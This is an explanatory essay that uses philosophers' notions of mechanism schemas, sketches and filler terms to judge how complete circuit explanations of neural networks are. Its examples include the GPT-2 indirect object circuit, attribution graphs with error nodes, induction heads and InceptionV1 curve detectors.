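# Mechanism schemas and sketches as a standard for partial circuit explanations of neural networks

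## What mechanism schemas and sketches are

Mechanism schemas and mechanism sketches are two kinds of incomplete description of how something works. A schema leaves out detail that researchers could supply, while a sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. Philosophers of science developed the distinction for molecular biology and neuroscience, where researchers often publish an account of a process long before they know all of it. Similarly, people who study artificial neural networks can often describe part of what happens inside a network when it performs a task, but it is then unclear how much of the performance they have explained.

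An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through layers of simple units. Training on examples, not a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between units, so you can't tell from the program's code how the network works. A component is any part of the network that a researcher singles out, from one unit to a whole layer. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that researchers think carries out a particular task. Suppose a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". A circuit for this would be the components that pick out "keys" as the subject and pass on that it is plural. Such a description omits most of the network, and probably much about the chosen components too.

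### Mechanisms and where their descriptions stop

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as a receptor on a nerve cell or a strand of DNA. Activities are what those things do, such as binding, diffusing or unwinding. A description needs both, because a list of parts doesn't explain how a change comes about. Organization covers where the parts sit, which way they face, and the order and speed of their activities. "Regular" means that the mechanism works the same way under the same conditions, at least most of the time. Some later definitions drop this requirement to include mechanisms that work only once or erratically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*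 (2015) recounts. That dispute matters little for a trained network, which runs much the same computation whenever it receives the same text.

Machamer and colleagues confined their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether their analysis fits cognitive mechanisms. But they also considered an algorithm that represents how the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. They hold that this algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once hardware runs it, though a very different one from the cell's. By the same reasoning, a neural network running on a chip is a mechanism.

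In a complete description, each stage of the mechanism brings about the next, with no step missing. Machamer and colleagues call this productive continuity and draw it as A → B → C. The letters stand for stages, and the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage produces the next. If nobody can specify the activity that leads from A to B, the explanation has a gap there, even if B always follows A.

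Machamer and colleagues' worked example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. A wave of positive charge spreads along the inside of the cell and repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein. The corkscrew rotates, which opens a pore through the membrane. The protein bends as this happens, and hairpin-shaped pieces move into the pore, where their pattern of charges makes it selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow into the cell and raise its voltage. A reader can see why each step leads to the next. Someone who recorded only that the charge arrived and that sodium then entered would be right about the beginning and the end but would not explain how one led to the other. Machamer and colleagues avoid the words "input" and "output" here because most of the starting conditions, such as the shape and position of the protein, are part of the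 mechanism and do not enter it from outside.

Every such account stops somewhere. Molecular biologists explain the opening of the channel by the repulsion of like charges, and they do not go on to explain the repulsion. The term for this is bottoming out: a description ends at parts and activities that a field accepts without further explanation. For molecular biology and molecular neurobiology, Machamer and colleagues name molecules and ions as the bottom parts, and they sort the bottom activities into four types:

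- geometrical and mechanical activities, such as fitting and turning
- electrochemical activities, such as attracting and bonding
- energetic activities, such as diffusion
- electromagnetic activities, such as the conduction of nerve impulses

Biologists rarely go further down, to the quantum physics of a chemical bond, although some problem might one day require it. The stopping point differs between fields and changes over time. So a description can be complete in this sense without reaching fundamental physics, as long as it runs from start to finish without a gap, in terms the field accepts at the time.

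### Schemas and sketches

In the 2000 paper, a mechanism schema is a shortened, abstract description of a type of mechanism, which a scientist can fill in with known parts and activities. The standard example is the central dogma of molecular biology, which James Watson diagrammed in 1965. Its simplest form is DNA → RNA → protein. Each arrow summarizes a complex process. The first is transcription, the copying of a DNA sequence into RNA, and the second is translation, the building of a protein from the RNA copy. A scientist makes a schema by removing detail from a particular case, for instance by replacing a specific DNA sequence with "any DNA sequence", much as algebra replaces a number with a letter. To use the schema, the scientist puts the detail back. For example, a biologist who fills in a specific order of DNA bases can predict the order of amino acids in the protein.

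A schema's abstraction (how little detail it includes) is separate from its scope (how many cases it fits). Watson's central dogma fits most protein synthesis in most species. In some RNA viruses, however, the schema is just RNA → protein, and in some retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. Machamer and colleagues point out that these viral schemas are just as abstract as Watson's but far narrower in scope. A single instance can also be described very abstractly, so a circuit diagram with three boxes and two arrows may look like a general law but hold for only one network.

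A sketch is also an abstraction, but either nobody can yet supply its bottom-level parts and activities, or whole stages are missing. Philosophers call an openly marked gap a black box. Researchers know what goes into it and what comes out, but not what happens in between. A sketch is useful because it shows where work remains, and that work may turn it into a schema.

Sometimes researchers have to abandon the sketch instead. Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, describes a proposal that the biologist John Cairns and colleagues made in 1988 to explain why *E. coli* bacteria seemed to produce more helpful mutations in challenging environments. They proposed that the cell made many variant RNAs, monitored them for success, and copied the successful one back into its DNA. The proposal left a black box where it should have explained how the cell could monitor success. Nobody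 ever filled it, and later research disproved the proposal.

Whether a diagram is a schema or a sketch depends on whether anyone can supply the missing detail, which is hard to tell from the diagram alone. According to Darden, Watson outlined protein synthesis in 1952 as a process that began with DNA, passed through some unknown stage involving RNA, and ended with a protein. This was a sketch, because the RNA stage was still unknown. By about 1970 biologists had worked out the details, and DNA → RNA → protein was a schema, textbook knowledge that anyone in the field could fill in as needed, even though the outline had hardly changed.

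### Filler terms and Craver's two scales

The 2000 paper contrasts sketches with schemas. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver instead places them on one continuum, with sketches near one end, an ideally complete description at the other, and schemas of varying abstraction in between. At the sketchy extreme he puts models that describe only what a system does and nothing inside it, including parts of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the nerve impulse. He developed these ideas at greater length the next year in *Explaining the Brain*, a book about what separates good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones. Weiskopf objects in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011) that the single continuum fails to distinguish false models from models that merely lack detail.

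Craver's most practical addition is the idea of a filler term, a word that names a role in a mechanism without specifying what activity fills it. Filler terms leave gaps that are harder to see than a black box or a question mark in a diagram. Craver's examples are "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". Neural network researchers routinely use several of these words.

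Such words are often harmless. A writer may use one openly as a placeholder for future work, or the field may already understand what it stands for, as with "coding" in DNA, which any molecular biologist can spell out in terms of bases and amino acids. Such a word does harm when it hides a failure of understanding. If "encode" stands for what Craver calls "some-process-we-know-not-what", and people forget that the word was provisional, they are left with an illusion of understanding. Neuroscientists disparagingly call people who make models of this kind "boxologists".

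The word "channel" was once a filler term and now refers to a known mechanism. Craver quotes the physiologist Bertil Hille, who recalled that at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins and determined their sequences, and the sodium channel, with its rotating corkscrew and charged pore, is now a textbook mechanism. The same sentence about channels could therefore contain a filler term in a 1968 paper but not in one written today, because today's author can say what "channel" stands for.

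The ideally complete description, at the far end of the continuum, includes every entity, property, activity and organizational feature relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Few models, if any, reach this point, and Craver does not urge scientists to try. Such a description would be too unwieldy for prediction and control, and people could not understand it because they cannot keep track of so many interactions at once. Working models leave out whatever makes no difference under the conditions in which people will use them. Craver calls a model pragmatically complete when it adequately answers the question someone asked. What needs explaining, and in how much detail, depends on that question. Once the question is settled, he argues, whether a given fact is relevant to the answer is objective and does not depend on anyone's interests.

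A second scale, which the 2000 paper mentions and Craver develops, runs from how-possibly models to how-actually models. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, and its maker may not know whether those parts exist. A slide rule multiplies numbers using two logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, a programmer can simulate aspects of vision in LISP without believing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A how-actually model describes the real parts, activities and organization that produce the phenomenon. How-plausibly models fall in between and fit the known constraints to varying degrees.

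Philosophers disagree slightly about what the scale from how-possibly to how-actually models measures. Craver's definition of a how-actually model seems to require that the model be true. Weiskopf thinks the scale measures evidence, because any one of several how-possibly models may turn out to be accurate, and each remains a guess until somebody tests it. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, agrees with Weiskopf and adds that improving a sketch requires changing the model by filling in missing detail, while moving a how-possibly model towards how-actually requires testing it but not necessarily changing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a how-possibly model that happens to be true is also a how-actually model, even if nobody knows it yet. The evidential reading is easier to use because researchers can inspect their evidence but cannot inspect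 the truth directly, though a well-supported model may still be wrong.

### An example: how cells make proteins

Machamer and colleagues' main case study, the history of research on protein synthesis, has examples of nearly everything above. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a definite order. By the early 1950s, two groups of scientists were working from different ends of the problem to find out how cells build such chains.

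In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis as biochemists understood it. It shows the production of ATP, which supplies the energy, and the activation of amino acids and their incorporation into a chain at small particles in the cell then known as microsomes. Machamer and colleagues call it an incomplete sketch because it lacks crucial entities and, worse, any activity that could put the amino acids in order. Darden's account suggests why these were missing. Biochemists had a standard schema for reactions of this type, in which reactants take up energy, form a high-energy intermediate with the help of enzymes, and combine into a product. The schema had no place for DNA and RNA, which are neither reactants nor products.

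The diagram does not mark the gap, although Zamecnik told Machamer and colleagues in a 1999 letter that he and his co-workers had been aware since 1944 that they needed to give DNA some role. A reader who had only the diagram would not have known that they were aware of the gap.

In 1954 Watson proposed an entity and an activity for the step that Zamecnik's diagram lacked. The physicist George Gamow had suggested that proteins form directly on the DNA double helix, with amino acids fitting into holes in it. Watson moved the holes to RNA because he knew of biochemical evidence that proteins form in association with RNA and not on DNA. In his proposal, the order of the RNA bases would determine the shapes of successive holes, each hole would accept a particular amino acid, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond into a chain.

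It was also false. In 1958, Belozersky and Spirin published research showing that DNA base sequences vary greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, which contain most of a cell's RNA, is very similar. Such similar RNA was unlikely to have holes different enough to produce each species' different proteins.

Biochemists and molecular biologists found the answer by working from opposite ends. Biochemists reasoned backwards from the finished protein. Forming the strong bonds between amino acids takes energy, so they inferred that a high-energy intermediate must come just before the protein. They isolated one and found, to their surprise, that it was attached to RNA. Molecular biologists reasoned forwards from DNA. Together, the two lines of work identified two further kinds of RNA. Transfer RNA brings each of the twenty amino acids to the ribosome. Messenger RNA, a linear copy of the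 DNA, fixes their order through weak hydrogen bonds between its bases and matching bases on the transfer RNAs. Watson had attributed this ordering to the shapes of holes. The ribosome holds everything in position and is the same for every protein.

Zamecnik's diagram and Watson's proposal failed in different ways and needed different repairs. Most of Zamecnik's diagram survived, and other people added to it. Watson was right that RNA does the ordering, but the central activity in his proposal had to be replaced. More detail, such as careful estimates of the holes' shapes, would not have fixed the proposal, because the holes do not exist. Machamer and colleagues accept that the holes still made protein synthesis intelligible by showing how it might possibly happen, which is a reason for caution about any explanation whose chief merit is that it makes sense. They label Watson's proposal inconsistently,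 calling it a schema in the text and a sketch in the caption to his diagram.

The two failings are also discovered in different ways. A careful reader of Zamecnik's diagram could have noticed, without an experiment, that nothing in it puts the amino acids in order. Reading Watson's diagram carefully would not have revealed its error, which biologists found only when they compared the RNA of different species.

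## Finding the gaps in a circuit explanation

A circuit explanation can leave out a step, as Zamecnik's diagram did, or get one wrong, as Watson's proposal did. A circuit published in 2022 is a good place to look for such faults, because other researchers have kept retesting it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

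Wang and colleagues do not sort their findings into schemas and sketches, so the classifications below are an interpretation of their paper, based on definitions from Machamer and colleagues and from Craver. A web page, Mechanistic Validity's *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism*, applies the 2000 definition of a mechanism to this circuit, but it has no named author, so it is weak evidence of how philosophers would classify the circuit.

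### How the circuit works

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each of its 12 layers reads these lists and adds to them. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's list at a time.

An attention head computes a query from the current token's list of numbers and a key from the list of each token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. If xᵢ is the list for token i, the head scores token j by xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ, turns the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to token i's list. W_QK and W_OV are tables of numbers set during training. An account of a head therefore has to explain both why it attends to particular tokens, which depends on W_QK, and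 what it writes, which depends on W_OV.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that matter for the task and sorted them into seven classes. They worked backwards from the output, as the biochemists had from the finished protein. They measured the logit difference, the score the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. They used path patching, which replaces what one head sends to a later component with what it would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference then drops sharply, the connection matters.

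In the sample sentence, Previous Token Heads first store at "went" the fact that the previous word was "John". At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John", while Induction Heads attend to "went" because of the information stored there. Both types of head output the position of the first "John". At the final "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this information from the second "John" and pass it to the Name Mover Heads, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

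| Heads | Activity | What the 2022 paper leaves unexplained | Is the label a filler term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token (2) | At "went", store that the word before was "John" | How the heads' weights produce this | No. They attend to the preceding token in random text too |
| Duplicate Token (3) | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position | Whether they compare the two words directly, and how they copy a position | Partly. It covers where they attend but not what they write |
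| Induction (4) | At the second "John", attend to "went" and write the position of the first "John" | How they write a position, when such heads normally copy a word | Partly, for the same reason |
| S-Inhibition (4) | At "to", turn the Name Movers' attention away from the first "John" | Why they attend to the second "John", and what the position signal consists of | Partly |
| Name Mover (3) | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score | Very little about the copying | No |
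| Negative Name Mover (2) | At "to", lower the score of names they attend to | Why the model has them | No |
| Backup Name Mover (8) | Take over when researchers disable the Name Movers | What makes them take over | Yes |

The label "Name Mover" describes an activity that has been tested. Wang and colleagues calculated what each Name Mover head would write if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The label "Backup" describes only when the heads matter. The eight backup heads behave in four different ways, and one of them seems to copy the subject's name, which is the wrong answer.

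"Inhibit" is on Craver's list of suspect words, and Wang and colleagues partly explain what it means here. The S-Inhibition Heads change the Name Movers' queries so that the first "John" matches them less well. Wang and colleagues fed in these heads' outputs from altered sentences to separate two signals, one carrying the name "John" and the other its position. Let S_tok be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it points to the other name, and let S_pos be 1 or −1 in the same way. The logit difference is then roughly 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok, so position matters more than twice as much as the name. They could not say exactly what the position signal was, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the name.

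Later experiments on GPT-2 small suggest instead that the signal depends mainly on whether the repeated name first came before or after the word "and". They also suggest that the label "inhibition" is only partly right. When the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the S-Inhibition Heads work partly by raising attention to the name after "and". *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) fills in other parts of the same circuit by identifying features that carry information between the heads, along with redundant paths between them. The term "inhibition" is therefore being replaced by a more detailed account, as "channel" was, but more of the detail is still missing. As published in 2022, the circuit was a sketch, though some of its steps were already clear enough for a schema.

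### Three tests, and what they miss

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole, by knocking out heads. They replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit, and K a set of the circuit's heads. C∖K means the circuit with K knocked out. The tests are:

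- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K in C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there should be some K that doesn't contain v for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The whole model has an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The circuit alone comes within 0.46 of that, so it keeps 87% of the performance. A simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built from about half the heads came even closer, within 0.1. A circuit can also outperform the whole model, as a set of 189 heads does in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the same three tests to how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

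A faithfulness test can't detect whether an explanation omits backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers in the whole model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. An explanation without those other heads could be perfectly faithful and still leave out much of how the model works. The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. On this test, the 26-head circuit did much better than the simpler one as long as Wang and colleagues chose K at random or knocked out one class of heads at a time.

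But there are too many possible sets K to try them all. Wang and colleagues had a program build K step by step to make the scores as bad as possible, and it found sets on which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mostly mix classes and follow no obvious pattern. One, for example, contains two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The sets show that something is missing from the circuit but give little idea of what. On this harder test, the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the simpler one.

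In the minimality test, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some K. The largest effect, about 37%, came from a Duplicate Token Head.

A circuit could pass the completeness test for every K and still be a sketch in Craver's sense. If someone offers the whole model as its own circuit, C and M are identical, so the score is zero for every K, but the circuit explains nothing. The minimality test would remove the heads that play no part, but this would only shorten the list of heads. Knockouts show which parts matter and how much, while Craver's ideal description also includes what the parts do and how they are organized. A circuit could therefore pass every knockout test even if each of its heads were a black box.

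Knockouts also reveal gaps only among the parts that researchers knock out. The circuit consists entirely of attention heads, and the MLPs run normally both in the circuit and in the model it is compared with. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer, and the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name now had a higher logit than the correct one. The MLPs clearly matter here, and Wang and colleagues list their effect among the things they do not understand.

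### What later tests of the circuit found

Faithfulness scores depend on how researchers knock out parts of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes of method can alter the scores a lot. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scores the indirect object circuit at 0.956 if the knocked-out heads output their averages, but at 0.644 if they output what they would for some other sentence, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the whole model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) reports statistical tests on six published circuits. Those that people had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

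Zhang and colleagues found a more specific gap by looking at the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small gets over 99% of these sentences right, so its mistakes hardly affect a score averaged over all of them. When the outputs of the knocked-out heads were replaced with averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit gave the correct name for most of the sentences the model got wrong, so it was better at the task than the model it was supposed to explain.

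They then searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes, and added 63 pairs of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case the restored heads changed the queries of the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, and the circuit answered "Courtney", as the model had, instead of "Sara".

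How serious this gap is depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name, the model's mistakes are a separate matter and the 26 heads explain it fairly well. If it is meant to explain which name the model chooses, right or wrong, the circuit leaves out dozens of relevant parts. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as explaining how the model performs the task, which fits the first reading better, but anyone using a circuit to diagnose failures needs the second.

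### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

An attention head is a large component that may do several unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic presented a method that uses smaller units called features. Each feature is active only occasionally and often responds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using features, then put it in the MLPs' place to create a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, limited to those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

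To study one prompt, researchers add an error node wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. The node equals that difference, so the final outputs match exactly. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each feature, error node or word of the prompt affects later features and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

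An error node openly marks a gap, which Zamecnik's diagram did not do. But it is less informative than an ordinary black box because it has arrows coming out and none going in. Sometimes error nodes make up most of what the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request in scrambled spelling for malware, and it refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

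Researchers can measure the size of these gaps. In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80, which means that features and prompt words supplied about 80% of the input to the nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The stricter replacement score, which counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, was 0.61. Neither number measures completeness in Craver's sense, since a feature counts as explained even if nobody knows what it does. Feature labels such as "say Austin" can be filler terms too. Even in simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

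Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs can be wrong as well as incomplete. A replacement model may reach the same output by different steps, in which case its graph is a how-possibly model of the original. Experiments such as the "California" one move it towards a how-actually model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graphs and the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. Predictions for the layers just after a change were fairly good, but errors built up over later layers.

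The graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words, and no node marks this large gap. The method takes the attention patterns, the weights that heads give to each token, from the original model and treats them as fixed. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer and looks finished, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

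### Induction heads as a schema

For "Aunt Sally", researchers already had a good idea of the missing step, because they had described it in much smaller models. It involves induction heads, which also appear in the indirect object circuit. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. A previous token head stores at B that A came before it. When A appears again, an induction head attends to B because A is stored there, and copies B to the output. This description doesn't specify A, B or the particular heads, so it works as a mechanism schema, like DNA → RNA → protein. To use it, a researcher has to say which heads perform these steps in a given model and how they detect a match.

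In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues filled in the first part with two heads, in layers 2 and 4, and the second part with heads in layers 5 and 6. They tested two of these later heads on repeated strings of random tokens. Both heads found the earlier match and raised the score of the token that had followed it.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills in the schema for Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. At "Sally", heads match a "first name" feature with a feature for titles that come before names, which carries over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt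 or uncle" feature in the keys of these heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common aunts' names instead. This fills much of the gap in the March graph, though the paper leaves open how word order affects the heads, for instance when a text mentions several aunts.

The indirect object circuit shows why we need to test whether each part of a schema applies. Its Induction Heads attend to "went", as the schema predicts. If the rest of the schema applied, they would also promote "went" as the next word, but their output instead gives later heads the position of the first "John". Someone who assumed the rest from the attention pattern would misdescribe the mechanism.

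The indirect object circuit might be a schema that fits other models. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, a larger version, and found that some of the heads that most directly affected its answer did not attend to the two names. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their random starting point. All six got at least 98.9% of the sentences right. To find the heads that carry the answer, He and colleagues replaced the activity of small groups of heads with their activity on a different sentence, and checked whether the answer changed to match. This took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models, though some of those five needed three under a stricter threshold for success.

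These counts rule out the claim that every such model uses the same number of heads for this job. They are compatible with a more abstract schema in which some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one, since either two or three heads could do the copying. To test that schema, researchers would have to trace the earlier steps in the other models too.

In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) offer a more systematic way to compare circuits. They describe each circuit by what causal tests reveal about its components and by a structural signature, a set of logical conditions that a program learns from examples. They compare signatures using θ-subsumption, in which one description covers a second if replacing variables in the first with specific terms makes it part of the second. This can be interpreted as close to what Machamer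 and colleagues mean by filling in a schema. Aljaafari and colleagues report that the signatures distinguish circuits better than earlier methods did and carry over to models of other sizes and families. Signatures could therefore help establish how widely a schema applies, but they would not fill the gaps in a sketch, because they can only include what researchers have already found out about the circuit.

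## Whether explanations of neural networks can be more than sketches

The gaps described so far are in descriptions of the computation itself, and further research could close many of them. Some philosophers think an explanation without these gaps could still be a sketch, because it doesn't describe the physical machinery that carries out the computation. They first made this argument about psychology. It extends to neural networks because researchers describe what a network's parts compute and hardly ever mention the chips it runs on.

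### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists often explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. For instance, a child can do long division because she can copy numbers, multiply, subtract and so on, and does these things in the right order. The philosopher Robert Cummins called this functional analysis. Such an analysis leaves out which parts of the child's brain have the simpler capacities, so many philosophers have considered it a different kind of explanation from a mechanistic one.

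Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch that omits some of the structure, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once the missing structure is filled in. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini calls functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning shortened ones. On this view, psychologists would be describing the same mechanisms as neuroscientists.

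In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Nothing can happen in a system without objects that take part in it, so a description of what happens is incomplete unless it includes those objects. Critics accept that activities need objects but deny that we have to describe them together. They add that different materials can perform the same function, so a description that leaves out the materials may apply to more cases. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* raises a different objection, that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with reasons about what such analyses should be.

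Weiskopf argues that some psychological models are good explanations without being sketches of anything. One of his examples is ALCOVE, a computer model of how people sort things into categories. It compares a new object with remembered examples, and "attentional gates" set how much each feature, such as size or colour, counts in the comparison. No particular place in the brain has to correspond to a gate, as long as attention affects people's judgements in the way the model describes. Researchers can still use ALCOVE to work out how judgements would change if people attended to different features. Weiskopf accepts that some psychological models may turn out to be sketches, but he argues that in other cases any added detail will be functional too, so it won't bring the model closer to a description of brain tissue.

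Weiskopf's hardest example for mechanists is JIM, a model of how people recognize objects from simple three-dimensional parts. Some of JIM's connections work at infinite speed, which is impossible in a brain. He considers them a useful fiction that stands for a real tendency of separate groups of neurons to fire in synchrony.

Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that both models are sketches. He sees no reason why the parts of a mechanism can't be spread across the brain, and brain imaging can locate such parts. He thinks the infinitely fast connections explain nothing and are a black box for whatever really synchronizes the neurons.

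Povich also cites a 2006 experiment by Hayworth and JIM's co-creator Biederman. People in a brain scanner saw pairs of line drawings, each with half of the object missing. The two drawings showed either different lines from the same parts of the object or different parts. Activity in a brain region usually drops when two images in a row activate it in the same way. In a region involved in recognizing objects, activity dropped when the parts were the same but not when they differed. This suggests that the region represents parts, as JIM does.

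The experiment supports one component of JIM. It doesn't show that JIM failed to explain anything before the scans, which is what Weiskopf and the mechanists disagree about. The parts are much easier to find in neural networks. An attention head has a known location, and even a feature spread over hundreds of neurons is an exact combination of their activations (the numbers the neurons output), which researchers can change. So Weiskopf's doubts about whether a model's components correspond to real parts are less of a concern here. But circuit explanations leave out the hardware, which could still be a problem.

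### Rabiza's argument and the curve detectors

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the idea of a mechanism sketch to neural networks. (XAI, or explainable AI, is research that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable.) Rabiza begins with the objection that explanations of networks fall short of Craver's ideal of completeness. A neural network is usually a mathematical specification, which a computer runs by multiplying tables of numbers. Except on some specialized chips, no physical object corresponds to a given unit of the network. A strict mechanist would therefore also want an account of how the hardware performs the computation.

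Rabiza concedes that functional analyses of networks don't meet this standard. They require hardware that has enough distinct states and keeps them apart reliably, but mechanical, electronic and magnetic devices could all do that, and the analyses don't describe how any of them would. Rabiza therefore classifies these analyses as mechanism sketches that deliberately leave out physical detail, and argues that they are good enough for explaining AI because people seldom need that detail to evaluate or improve a network. Rabiza also compares networks to Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape. We can explain what a Turing machine computes by describing what its parts do, even if nobody builds one.

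Rabiza uses a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI to show how far researchers can get without considering the hardware. The team studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and focused on ten neurons in its fifth layer that seemed to detect curves. For each neuron in the first five layers, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, and they used these images to sort the neurons into families. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. The earliest neurons in this path respond to simple edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these edges into lines and rough curves, which the curve detectors then combine.

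The neurons might instead have been detecting particular curved objects. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how the researchers ruled this out with artificial images. The neurons responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shapes were filled in. One of the researchers then built the inferred algorithm into a blank network by setting the weights by hand. On the same images, the hand-built curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

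Rebuilding a circuit by hand tests whether its description leaves out a necessary step, which knockouts don't test. If the description had left out a step that curve detection requires, the hand-built network should have failed. The explanation therefore seems to come close to productive continuity for the path from image to curve detector. But the two networks' responses are similar rather than identical, so the trained network might still do more along this path than the hand-built one does.

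The explanation also covers very little of InceptionV1. Curve detection involves about 50,000 of the network's five or six million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or about 1%. The network has 22 layers, and the study doesn't explain how the later ones use curves to decide what an image shows. So as an explanation of how InceptionV1 classifies images, the curve circuit omits far more of the computation than Rabiza's point about hardware suggests.

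### Missing hardware and missing steps

Leaving out the hardware is different from leaving out a step in the computation. If an engineer recorded every voltage in a chip while GPT-2 small completed the sentence about Mary and John, the recording alone would not show what makes the Backup Name Mover Heads take over when researchers disable the Name Movers. An explanation of that would apply to any chip that runs the model correctly.

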